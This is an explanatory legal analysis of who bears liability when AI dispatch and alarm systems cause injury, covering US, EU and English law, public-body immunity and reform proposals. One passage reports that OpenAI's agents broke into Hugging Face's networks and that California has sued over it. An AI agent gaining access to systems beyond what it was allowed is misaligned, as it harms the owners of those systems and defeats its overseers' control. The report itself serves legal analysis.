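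In the imagined fire, the ruling would make the homeowner's claim depend partly on how the company tested its software. Forgetting to test with a television on might be ordinary negligence, and the homeowner could then recover very little for the damaged house. Ignoring a series of reports that the software was cancelling real fire calls would look much more like gross negligence. The lodger never signed the contract, so its limit on liability may not apply to the lodger's claim.

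Product liability would be a better route against the vendor if courts accept that software is a product. The traditional definition covers physical goods, and American courts have disagreed about whether to extend it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a company that runs chatbots. The judge treated its app as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. That distinction would favour the lodger, whose complaint is about design: the system cancels fire calls too easily.

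More cases are under way. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports product liability and negligence claims on behalf of teenagers and adults harmed by chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the two product liability claims, out of ten in the complaint, as the most consequential because they raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. The facts are very different from dispatching firefighters, but a ruling that software supplied online is a product would make a claim against an alarm vendor easier in that state.

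Under California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the alarm company nor the vendor could use that defence in a California court. They could still argue that their conduct did not cause the burns, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. The statute creates no new right to compensation. Its effect is close to the Taskforce's view of English law, but it leaves the courts less room to disagree.

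Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some civil claims when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the AI works and where it fails. The RISE Act would probably not protect the alarm vendor, because alarm monitoring is not that kind of profession. Both bills went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends.

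### California's suit over OpenAI's agents

The most direct American test of liability for autonomous AI so far arose outside emergency management. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A coalition of state attorneys general alleges that the agents gained access to several networks and that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of building AI without proper safeguards.

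Foreseeability is likely to be central, since Assembly Bill 316 appears to prevent OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense. The company could argue that it had no reason to expect this kind of attack from a system it was testing. California could reply that a developer which gives agents the means to attack computers should expect some agents to attack the wrong computers. If the court accepts a broad description of what was foreseeable, it will be easier to hold an alarm vendor responsible for a mistake nobody had imagined in detail.

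The case may offer less guidance on injury claims, because a person with burns, unlike a state that wants to protect the public, has to prove what would have happened if the crew had arrived. A settlement would also leave the legal questions open.

### If nobody had been careless

So far, the lodger's claim has been helped by the fact that the company and the vendor skipped an obvious test. Suppose instead that the lodger suffered the same burns, but they had tested the software thoroughly, including with televisions. They found that it cancelled one real fire call in 50,000, whereas the company's human operators had wrongly cancelled one in 5,000. An employee could see each cancellation, but the one in this case looked entirely normal.

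In England the lodger would probably lose. Replacing a service with one that makes a tenth as many mistakes would be hard to call careless, and the software is not a product. Under the statement, as quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the lodger would bear the loss. The homeowner would do little better unless the alarm company had promised never to miss a fire.

Under the EU directive, the lodger could still win against the vendor, but the outcome would depend on what people are entitled to expect. The vendor would compare its software with human operators. The lodger would reply that an alarm system is meant to bring firefighters to a fire, and that this one did the opposite. No court has yet applied the new rules to AI, so it is hard to predict which argument a court would prefer. If the lodger won, the vendor would have to compensate people for rare mistakes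 that it had done everything reasonable to avoid, and it could include that cost in the price of the software.

In the United States the result would depend on the state, even if its courts treat software as a product. In California the lodger could argue that the software failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. If the lodger makes the second argument, the vendor may have to prove that the risks do not outweigh the benefits. The software's better record would help the vendor much more against the second argument than against the first. Many other states require the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible. The lodger might propose that the software should never cancel a call until it has spoken to someone who can give a password. The vendor would then argue that this design would send crews to false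 alarms such as burnt toast, leaving them unavailable for real fires.

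## When the deployer is a public emergency service

The alarm company that turned back the fire crew was a private business, but public bodies run most of the dispatch centres, fire departments and ambulance services that use AI, including those in Seattle and New Orleans. The law shielded such bodies from many claims long before they used AI. The idea that nobody is liable when AI causes harm in a safety role is closest to true for them, although the obstacle is usually this older law on government liability.

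### Duties owed to the public at large

American courts often dismiss claims against emergency services under the public duty doctrine. A city that has to provide a fire service owes that duty to the public as a whole, so an injured person can sue only if the city also owed a duty to them individually. One common exception is a special relationship, which can arise when a dispatcher promises a caller help and the caller relies on the promise.

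In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), the Washington Supreme Court limited the doctrine for 911 responses. Delaura Norg called 911 in 2017 because her husband would not wake up. She gave the right address, three blocks from a fire station, and the dispatcher passed it on. The crews assumed the call had come from a nursing home that often raised alarms, and drove past the Norgs' building to get there. They reached her husband about 16 minutes after the call began. He survived a heart attack but, according to the claim, suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen.

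Seattle argued that the doctrine covers every claim over a 911 response. The court disagreed, five to four, as MRSC's *A Duty to All is a Duty to No One* (2023) reports. Once the city began to respond, it owed the Norgs an ordinary duty to take reasonable care. The court did not decide whether the crews had been careless or had caused Fred's injuries.

The crews expected the next call to come from the usual place, which is roughly the mistake a system trained on past calls might make. The city's duty arose because it had begun to respond, regardless of what caused the error, so the same duty should exist if software picks the wrong address.

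The ruling is less useful to a caller if software screens them out before anyone responds. In an earlier Washington case, *Cummins v. Lewis County*, a caller reported a medical emergency and hung up before asking for help or hearing that it was coming. The court held that the county had no duty to send an ambulance. A transfer to Seattle's nurse line falls somewhere between the two cases. Judge Keenan's finding that the city owed Pamela Hogan a duty of care suggests that transferred callers can reasonably argue that the city owes them one too, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

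### Immunity for 911 calls

Even if a city owes a caller a duty, a statute may protect the city from liability. *Can I Sue a 911 Dispatcher?* (Ellison, 2022) explains that dispatchers and first responders in most states are immune from claims of ordinary negligence, but generally not from claims of gross negligence or intentional harm. The usual justification is that dispatchers cannot work properly if they fear a lawsuit over every decision.

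The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Wilson v. City of Jersey City* (2012) concerned a 911 call that a man made during an attack in an apartment across the hall. According to Legal Newsline's *N.J. SC*, the court held that the state's immunity covers both the operators who mishandle a call and the public bodies that employ them. In Wisconsin, victims who win may still recover little. *Milwaukee 911 delay* (Kraemer, 2026) reports that the state caps damages at $50,000, a small part of what lifelong care for a brain injury can cost.

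Legislatures worded these immunities differently, and the wording could decide whether they cover AI. The Arizona Legislature's *12-713. Providers of emergency services; civil liability* protects "all decisions made" in good faith in providing 911 services, "regardless of technology platform", except for wanton or wilful misconduct. It does not specify who or what must make the decision. Legislators were probably thinking of phone and radio networks, but a city could argue that dispatch software is another platform. Software cannot act in good or bad faith, so a court would presumably consider whether the people who ran it acted in good faith.

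Missouri's immunity covers developing, adopting, operating or implementing a 911 system, according to the Local Government Deskbook's *Section 9.39 Emergency Telephone Service (911) Immunity* (2017). A Missouri city could therefore claim protection for buying and running the AI without arguing that the software itself is immune. PocketLaw's *Section 29-20-108 immunity of emergency communications district boards* gives Tennessee's version, which applies to employees who manage, supervise or perform 911 work and meet the state's training requirements. An AI call-taker is not an employee and cannot complete the training, but its human supervisor might be immune from liability for supervising it poorly.

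### Federal disaster decisions

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim compensation for wrongs by federal employees, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* explains, but it excludes claims about discretionary functions. The Stafford Act, the main statute on federal disaster relief, similarly excludes claims about discretionary decisions by the agencies and employees who carry it out. After Hurricane Katrina, relatives of people who died in New Orleans sued over the government's failure to provide food, water and medical help. In *Freeman v. United States* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because officials had discretion over how to deliver aid.

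Courts apply a two-step test that the Supreme Court set out in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and developed in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). They first ask whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action, there was no choice and the government loses its protection. If there was a choice, they ask whether it was the kind of judgement that rests on social, economic or political policy.

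The government has been immune from liability in some emergency cases but not others, according to CaseyGerry, a California law firm. It was immune for its decisions about how to divide resources among several fast-moving fires, but not when park medics failed to stabilise a crash victim's spine, because that was an ordinary medical judgement. An agency would therefore find it easier to defend AI that allocates fire engines across a region than AI that advises a medic about one patient.

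Operating limits could affect whether an agency had any discretion. If a federal agency's written policy requires human approval for road closures, and staff let its software close a road without approval, the agency would struggle to argue that staff had discretion to break the rule. Vaguer limits would protect the agency better, which gives agencies an unfortunate incentive to write them.

Federal courts also disagree about whether immunity requires that someone actually weighed the policy reasons for a decision. *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* (Sisk, 2025) argues that lower courts routinely grant immunity for policy reasons that government lawyers think of afterwards.

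In 2017, a GPS device led an FBI agent to the wrong house in Atlanta, and his team raided a family's home. The government argued that finding a suspect's house was open to policy analysis, without claiming that the agent had weighed any policy. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived the family's case but did not decide whether protection from liability requires officials to have actually exercised discretion. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case counts nine federal appeals courts that do not require this and only one that takes a stricter view. Under the majority approach, a federal dispatcher who approves AI advice by habit could be as well protected as one who considers it carefully.

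### Whether immunity covers a choice made by software

Discretionary immunity protects the judgement of public officials. If an AI system diverts an ambulance without human approval, a court would have to decide whose judgement that was. No American court appears to have ruled on this.

Section 820.2 of California's Government Code (reproduced in Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 820.2*) protects "a public employee" from liability for injuries resulting from "the exercise of the discretion vested in him". An injured person would argue that software is not an employee and that the law has given it no discretion. The California Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Montoya* (1995) also supports a narrow reading. The immunity covers basic policy decisions in which officials consciously balanced the risks and advantages, even if badly, but not the routine work of carrying out a policy, such as a bus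 driver's decision whether to step in when one passenger attacks another.

Indiana has a similar rule. In *City of Beech Grove v. Beloat* (Justia), a case about a hole in a street, the state's highest court refused to grant the city immunity before trial because the city had not shown that it had consciously weighed the risks.

A county could reply that its officials exercised discretion when they chose the software and set its limits, and that any diversion within those limits results from their decision. If they had debated how many delayed patients to accept in order to reach more cardiac arrests in time, they would have made the kind of policy decision that the immunity protects. This argument defends the limits well, but it is less convincing if the software misreads a call, because no one chose that error after weighing the risks.

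Defeating the immunity may not be enough. A public body in California is liable only under a statute, and the main statute covers wrongs by its employees. According to a 2015 appeal ruling quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, a jury cannot assess such a claim unless it knows which employee was involved. If the diversion was not an employee's act, the county is not liable under that statute and does not need the immunity. Assembly Bill 316 may stop the county from using the AI's autonomy as a defence, but the injured person would still have to identify a careless employee. Both sides would probably argue about an earlier human decision, such as a manager's choice to skip a test, and whether that was policy.

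The federal exclusion protects an agency's discretion as well as an employee's, according to the text in Advocate Magazine's *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception*. An agency could therefore claim that its software exercises the agency's own discretion. But a federal claim must also be based on a wrong by an employee. A victim could not avoid this requirement by arguing that the software is inherently dangerous because, according to the LSU Law Center, the Act does not allow strict liability for ultrahazardous activities.

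One traditional reason for immunity is that fear of lawsuits might make officials timid. That reason does not apply to software, and California's Supreme Court had already given it little weight for staff, because their employers usually pay. The other reason is that judges should not second-guess policy decisions that belong to elected officials and government agencies. This reason applies equally well when officials write their policy into software. Together, these reasons support immunity for the policy but not for the software's mistakes in applying it.

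Some states also deny immunity for "ministerial" duties, which the State Bar of Wisconsin defines as duties that do not depend on an officer's judgement. A fixed-rule program that sends two engines to every building fire leaves nothing to judgement, so immunity might not cover a failure to send the second. Weighing many factors, as a machine-learning system does, looks more like protected discretion. An agency might then gain protection by choosing the system that is harder to check, which would be perverse.

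A further question is whether software may exercise public power at all. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, find no inherent barrier in American administrative law to replacing human judgement with AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which draws some examples from Australia, says that the officer who holds a statutory power must make any decision affecting a person's rights. If a court agreed, an agency that had handed such a decision to software would have a weaker claim to immunity for it.

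A union representing dispatchers in Onondaga County, New York, has sued, arguing that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues*, 2026). The dispute is about jobs and non-emergency calls, but the court may have to decide whether employees use the AI as a tool or the AI does their work. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, quoted in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), call this the key question about AI vendors in government.

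### Fire and ambulance services in England

English public bodies have no general immunity from negligence claims, so disputes are mostly about whether they owed a duty of care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left public authorities out of its statement, so the best guide is a series of cases about human mistakes.

In *Capital and Counties v Hampshire* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a fire service has no duty to answer a call or to fight a fire competently, but is liable if it carelessly makes matters worse. Hampshire's service was liable because an officer had ordered the sprinklers turned off in a burning building. In a London case the court decided at the same time, the service was not liable for a crew that had left without checking nearby premises where a fire later broke out. By the same logic, a fire service would probably not be liable if its AI failed to predict where a fire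 would spread, but might be if the AI shut off working sprinklers.

Ambulance services owe a wider duty of care than other emergency services. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack, without a good explanation, and she stopped breathing before she got to hospital. The Court of Appeal held that the service owed her a duty of care once it had accepted the call. Lord Woolf, who gave the main judgment, suggested that the position might be different if the service had too few ambulances or had to choose between patients. AI dispatch systems are largely meant to make such choices, so this reservation may matter more as services adopt them.

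Wrong information can also make a public body liable. In *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable and ruled that the receptionist's lack of medical training made no difference. A trust probably could not escape this liability by giving the receptionist's job to a chatbot, but the courts have not yet had to decide.

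The Supreme Court took a more restrictive approach to police liability in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Officers attended a crash on an icy road, put up a warning sign, then took it away and left the ice untreated. Another crash soon killed Malcolm Tindall. The court held that the police owed him no duty because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. It accepted that a public body can be liable for making matters worse by discouraging someone else from helping, if it knows or should know that it is doing so. The driver in the earlier crash had been warning other motorists until the police arrived, but the claim did not show that the officers knew or should have known this.

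An AI system that tells callers help is on its way could discourage them from seeking other help. Suppose it wrongly tells a family that an ambulance is five minutes away, and they turn down a neighbour's offer to drive to the hospital. The ambulance service should know that people act on such messages, so the family would have a better argument than Tindall's widow did.

### Robodebt and the duty to design carefully

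Australia's Robodebt scandal produced the most developed argument that public bodies owe a duty of care when they design an algorithm. The scheme used automated calculations to demand repayments from people on welfare benefits. It wrongly treated their income as earned evenly over time, and the government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people (Sales, 2025, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*). The victims' class action included a negligence claim against the government.

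*Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2025) concerns welfare systems in Britain, and its argument starts by separating policy from operations. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders damaged a yacht after the officers supervising them had gone to bed. Running an open institution was a matter of policy, but supervising the offenders was an operational task that required care. Qian reasons that deciding to use an algorithm is likewise a matter of policy, while processing people's information and acting on the results are operational tasks.

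Qian next extends the duty to the system's design, because the design determines how the system treats everyone. The argument relies on *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972), in which a council was liable after its inspector carelessly approved a house's foundations. Lord Denning held that the council's control over building work brought a responsibility to use that control carefully. A government has even more control over an automated system, and the people affected can do little to protect themselves.

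No court has accepted this argument for algorithms. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the Robodebt settlement in 2021, condemned the government's conduct but doubted that the victims could establish a duty of care, calling the claim "novel and untested". Their separate claim for the return of the money was stronger. Qian acknowledges that the House of Lords later overruled *Dutton* on financial losses, and that English courts now rely less on the distinction between policy and operations.

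The argument is in some ways stronger for emergency services. *Dutton* was later overruled because the homeowner's loss was purely financial, whereas courts are much readier to compensate physical injury. But Robodebt took money from people, while dispatch software more often fails to bring help in time, and English law seldom requires anyone to help. Under *Kent v Griffiths*, however, an ambulance service owes the patient a duty of care once it has accepted a call. A duty to design carefully therefore seems a modest extension for ambulance services and a much larger one for fire services.

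American federal courts could reach a different result. CaseyGerry cites a ruling that the government is generally immune for the design of a course of action but not for its implementation. A victim's lawyer would need to distinguish a technical fault, such as misunderstanding callers with strong accents, from an aim officials chose, such as putting cardiac arrests first.

English claimants can also ask a court to review whether a public body acted lawfully. Sales describes the *Bridges* case, in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An ambulance trust would owe a similar duty before using AI on emergency calls. Judicial review can stop an unlawful system, but it does not usually compensate someone the system has already injured.

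### Staff, vendors and contracts

Immunity from lawsuits does not protect a dispatcher from discipline, and it can make a moral crumple zone worse. In California, a public employee who is sued can usually have the employer pay for the defence and any damages, unless the employee acted in bad faith, so discipline is the bigger risk for staff. If the law bars a family's claim against the city, an internal investigation may be the only process that assigns fault, and the city can suspend a dispatcher but not a vendor's engineer.

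Families who cannot sue the city may sue the vendor instead, since a public body's immunity does not automatically cover its suppliers. Some immunities are broad enough to cover suppliers too. Arizona's protects "a person" or a "provider" as well as public bodies, and Missouri's covers a public agency's agents, who might include a contractor. A supplier to the federal government can also have a defence if it followed the government's reasonably precise specifications. The Supreme Court recognised this defence for military equipment in 1988.

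The contract between a city and its software vendor determines who finally pays a claim. The city will want an indemnity, which is a promise by the vendor to cover the cost of claims. The vendor will want to cap that amount and have the contract state that its software only advises while the city's staff decide. Suppose a court orders the city to pay $5 million for a death, and the contract caps the vendor's contribution at a year's fees of $200,000. Taxpayers then pay the remaining $4.8 million, even if the fault was almost entirely in the software.

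If the city is immune and the family sues the vendor, the cap does not bind the family. But the vendor could use the clause about staff decisions as evidence that the city had agreed to check its advice. The family might lose that case because the court blames the dispatcher, whom the family cannot sue because of the immunity. A public body can reduce this risk by refusing to promise checks that its staff have no time to make.

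### An ambulance sent to the wrong patient

A man in Tacoma, Washington, has chest pain. His daughter calls 911, and a dispatcher tells her that an ambulance is coming. When it is four minutes away, the city's AI system misreads the transcript of another call as reporting a cardiac arrest. That caller has hurt her wrist, but the ambulance turns towards her. Nobody tells the daughter, another ambulance arrives 20 minutes later, and the man suffers brain damage that the first crew would have prevented. The table compares four ways the diversion could have happened. In the version set in England, an NHS ambulance trust replaces the city.

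| How it happened | Likely result in Washington | Likely result in England | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher considers the AI's advice and accepts it | The city owes a duty, but loses only if a reasonable dispatcher would have seen the mistake | Similar, though the trust may argue that it had to choose between patients | How far a dispatcher may rely on AI |
| A dispatcher approves it by habit without reading the transcript | The city is probably liable | The trust is probably liable | Whether a good safety record for the AI would excuse the habit |
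| The AI acts within its operating limits | Uncertain: the family must show careless limits or testing, and the city may claim immunity for the limits | The family probably loses if the trust set and tested the limits carefully | Whether the software's choice can itself breach the duty |
| The AI acts outside its operating limits | The city is probably liable if reasonable testing or monitoring would have prevented it | The trust is probably liable on the same condition | Whether the malfunction is enough to prove carelessness |

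If a dispatcher was involved, the case is close to *Norg*, because the city had begun to respond and its employee then sent the ambulance to the wrong place. A dispatcher who read both transcripts and had reason to trust the AI may have acted reasonably. One who clicked without reading is much like the crews who assumed the call came from the nursing home. The city might cite a Washington statute that protects emergency medical staff who act in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent, but that statute concerns medical care, and no crew had reached the man.

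In England, Lord Woolf's reservation about choosing between patients would help the trust most if the dispatcher had actually weighed one patient against the other, and little if the dispatcher never read the transcript. It also seems a poor fit for these facts, because the trust had enough ambulances but misjudged the other patient's condition.

Now suppose the limits let the AI divert an ambulance to any call it rates as a cardiac arrest, so nobody approved this diversion. In Washington, a local government is liable for its own wrongful conduct as well as its employees'. This may spare the family the Californian difficulty of identifying a careless employee, but they would still have to show that the city had been careless. The city could argue that its limits were a policy decision. Washington's courts protect such decisions only if they were made at a high level and after officials had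 consciously weighed the risks, so the case might depend on the minutes of a meeting. If a manager had accepted the vendor's default settings without discussion, the argument would probably fail.

Finally, suppose the limits forbid the AI to divert an ambulance from anyone with chest pain, but a software update has disabled that rule. Neither the city nor the trust could say it had chosen this result. The family would ask why nobody had tested the update or noticed earlier breaches. If the vendor had installed the update overnight without warning, the public body might have done nothing wrong, and the family would have a better claim against the vendor.

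The daughter may have a further claim in England whichever way the diversion happened. The trust had told her that an ambulance was coming and did not correct this when it became misleading. If she would otherwise have driven her father to hospital in time, *Darnley* gives her a good argument by analogy, although the dispatcher's statement, unlike the hospital receptionist's in that case, was true when made.

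In Phoenix, Arizona, the family would probably lose a lawsuit against the city in all four versions unless they could prove wanton or wilful misconduct. For many American families, the outcome would depend more on the state they live in than on whether a person or an AI system diverted the ambulance.

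## Ways to assign liability for autonomous AI

The Tacoma family would have the weakest case if the AI had diverted the ambulance within limits the city had carefully set and tested. Even if the city had no immunity, they would probably recover nothing under negligence law, because nobody had been careless. Some reform proposals would compensate them anyway. Others would make carelessness easier to prove, or stop the city from relying on immunity. The table applies the main proposals to the father's brain damage.

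| Proposal | Who pays | What the family must prove | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the deployer | The city | The AI's action caused the injury | Choosing reliable software and tight limits, or avoiding AI |
| Strict liability for the maker | The vendor | The software caused the injury and, in most versions, was defective | Testing and updating software, or leaving the emergency market |
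| Liability that follows control | Whoever had practical control | Carelessness, judged by how much control each party had | Keeping logs and building override controls |
| Compulsory insurance that pays first | The insurer, which may recover from others | The AI's action caused the injury | Safety measures that lower the premium |
| Public compensation fund | Taxpayers, or vendors through a levy | The injury falls within the scheme | Little, unless the levy rises with the harm |
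| Waived immunity | The city | Carelessness in choosing, testing or limiting the AI | Testing before letting AI act alone |
| Legal standard for oversight | The city or the vendor | Oversight fell below the standard | Better displays, training and monitoring |
| Legal personality for AI | The AI, from money that someone gives it | The AI committed a legal wrong | Giving the AI as little money as the law allows |

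### Charging the service or the vendor

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which would still have required victims to prove fault.

English law already has a similar rule for aircraft. Under the Civil Aviation Act 1982, an aircraft's owner generally pays for damage that the aircraft, or anything falling from it, causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The rule probably covers drones. If a fire service's drone dropped water on a bystander, the service would have to pay regardless of how the software chose its target.

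Strict liability for AI mistakes alone could push services towards the more dangerous option, even though it seems fair to charge a service that chose the software, set its limits and benefits from the time it saves. Suppose an ambulance service takes 2,000 stroke calls a year. Its staff wrongly rank ten of them as minor, its software would wrongly rank four, and each mistake does $1 million of harm. If the service is liable for staff mistakes only when they are careless, and three of the ten are, it pays $3 million a year when it relies on staff. With the software, it would pay for all four mistakes, or $4 million. It would therefore save money by relying on staff, although six more patients would be harmed each year. Strict liability for human mistakes too would remove this incentive, because the service would pay $10 million with staff and $4 million with software, but it would change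 the law for every emergency call.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms in the United States, but suggests easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars. Dispatch software proven to outperform staff might deserve the same treatment.

The vendor can correct a fault for every customer at once and spread the cost across its sales. A law stricter than the EU's new directive could make the vendor pay without proof of a defect. However, the vendor does not decide how many ambulances a city has or when the software may divert them. Weil and colleagues also point out that failures can be correlated when many applications depend on one model. A faulty update could bring claims from dozens of cities in the same week, and a small vendor might be unable to pay them.

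Medical implants provide some evidence of what happens when lawsuits reach suppliers of materials. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont won but spent millions of dollars on its defense, and some suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022) found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* that patenting of new implants then fell sharply, while patenting of the materials did not clearly change.

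In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from liability and left the implant makers liable. The maker of a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position to those suppliers, since emergency services are a tiny part of its market. If it faced strict liability for every misdirected ambulance, it might forbid emergency services from using its model. A similar law for emergency AI could make the company that sells the dispatch product liable, and the model's maker liable only if it had been careless.

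### Making the AI itself liable

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament had rejected it too. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI compare it to companies, which are legal persons although they have no minds. A company can own property, make contracts and be sued, so a victim does not have to work out which employee caused the harm. If dispatch software had the same status, the Tacoma family would have one obvious defendant.

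Most lawyers who reject legal personhood for AI do so for practical reasons. Unlike a company, the software would have no assets except what somebody gave it. If that money came from an insurance policy, the policy could pay a victim's family without the software being a person. A vendor might also shield itself from liability by placing a risky product in a legal "person" with very little money. *Of, for, and by the people* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) warns about this kind of abuse. It would also be hard to identify the person when a thousand copies of a model were running and the vendor replaced them all every month.

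Making AI more capable would overcome only some of these objections. An agent that managed its own money could in principle pay damages, but its maker would still have a reason to keep little money in its account.

### Liability that follows control

Interface proposes using its five levels of autonomy to guide courts on how much care to expect from each party. The user would remain mostly liable at the two lowest levels. At levels three and four, responsibility would begin to shift to developers and integrators. At the highest level, developers and providers would bear more of it because the user can do little to prevent a mistake. The proposal should also encourage developers to build logs, approval steps and emergency stops into their systems.

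Shifting liability to the vendor as the system becomes more autonomous would be fair to a dispatcher who cannot see what the software is doing, but too generous to a city that gives up control on purpose. If the city stopped asking dispatchers to approve ambulance diversions, some of the liability would shift to the vendor, even if the vendor had advised against the change. The city would have less control over each diversion but would still decide whether the AI could divert ambulances at all. A better rule would make the city liable for letting the AI act in unsuitable conditions and the vendor liable for failures in conditions the vendor had approved.

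### A legal standard for human oversight

Htin would keep negligence law but define adequate human oversight more precisely. The proposal starts from a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

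Suppose a city's AI has a one in five chance each year of making a wrong diversion that does $5 million of harm, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. A second dispatcher could review each diversion for $300,000 a year, and the review is worth only as much as the harm it prevents. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong diversions, the review prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year and the city should pay for it. If the reviewer approves nearly everything and catches a tenth, the review prevents $100,000 and the city should spend the money on something else. A court that compared the cost of the review with the full $1 million would require it even in the second case. The cost should also include any harm to other patients from the delay that the review causes.

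Htin accepts that the formula is hard to apply to AI. If a system detects patterns that people cannot see, the burden of checking it "effectively approaches infinity", and a deployer might escape liability by arguing that no reasonable check existed. Htin therefore proposes specific duties:

- Deployers would have to design the work so that people can really intervene. This could mean recording a judgement before seeing the AI's, displaying the system's uncertainty and training staff on how it fails. American rail regulators already require training on the limits of automated train control.
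- Courts would presume that a developer was negligent if its AI caused harm that nobody could explain, unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks.
- Deployers and developers would both monitor the system in use, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Over time this would give courts and insurers a better estimate of P.

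The duties on deployers suit dispatch centres well, because a family's lawyer could check whether staff had received the training. The developer's defence is weaker. Texas already protects developers that follow the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but that framework mainly tells organisations how to manage risks. A vendor could complete every step and still sell software that mistakes a wrist injury for a cardiac arrest, so it should also have to show that it tested for that kind of error.

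Htin prefers negligence to strict liability partly because AI changes after sale, so a continuing duty suits it better than a single test for defects. This argument is weaker in the EU, where vendors remain liable for defects in their later updates.

### How British law treats automated vehicles

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles is the most detailed precedent for paying victims without first deciding who was at fault. The compensation rules are in the part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 headed "Automated vehicles". The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules on vehicle approval and criminal offences.

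1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer and has to prove that the car caused the accident, at least in part, while driving itself. There is no need to prove a defect or carelessness.
2. The insurer pays, though a court can reduce the amount if the cyclist was partly to blame. If the owner had ignored a safety-critical update, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but may be able to recover the money from the owner.
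3. The insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the maker of a defective sensor. If there is no such person, the insurer bears the loss.
4. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the car drove.
5. The government can suspend the car's authorisation. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it can also order the responsible company to compensate road users if the company broke a requirement of the scheme.

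That company is the "authorised self-driving entity". The government must designate one for every authorised vehicle, and the entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent. Each authorisation states where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, which gives its operating limits legal force. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

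The user-in-charge loses protection if they fail to take over in time after a request from the car. The Act requires that the person can perceive the request and has long enough to prepare, and that the car can cope safely if they do not respond. Someone who deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its limits is not protected, and drink-driving remains an offence. These rules work against the moral crumple zone, because the person becomes responsible again only after a fair chance to take control.

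Much of this does not yet apply in practice. The insurance rules took effect in April 2021, but only for vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the 2024 Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit the statement in 2027. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the whole Act into effect that year.

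Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). In September, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London under a different legal route, which keeps a licensed driver in the seat and responsible throughout. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that no operator in London had then completed even the first stage of the permit process. The scheme is a good model in principle, but there is little experience of how victims fare under it.

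The trade press article *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's objection that the draft safety principles do not require competence from the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. Emergency software has the same weakness if a city's own technicians can change its settings after the vendor has tested it.

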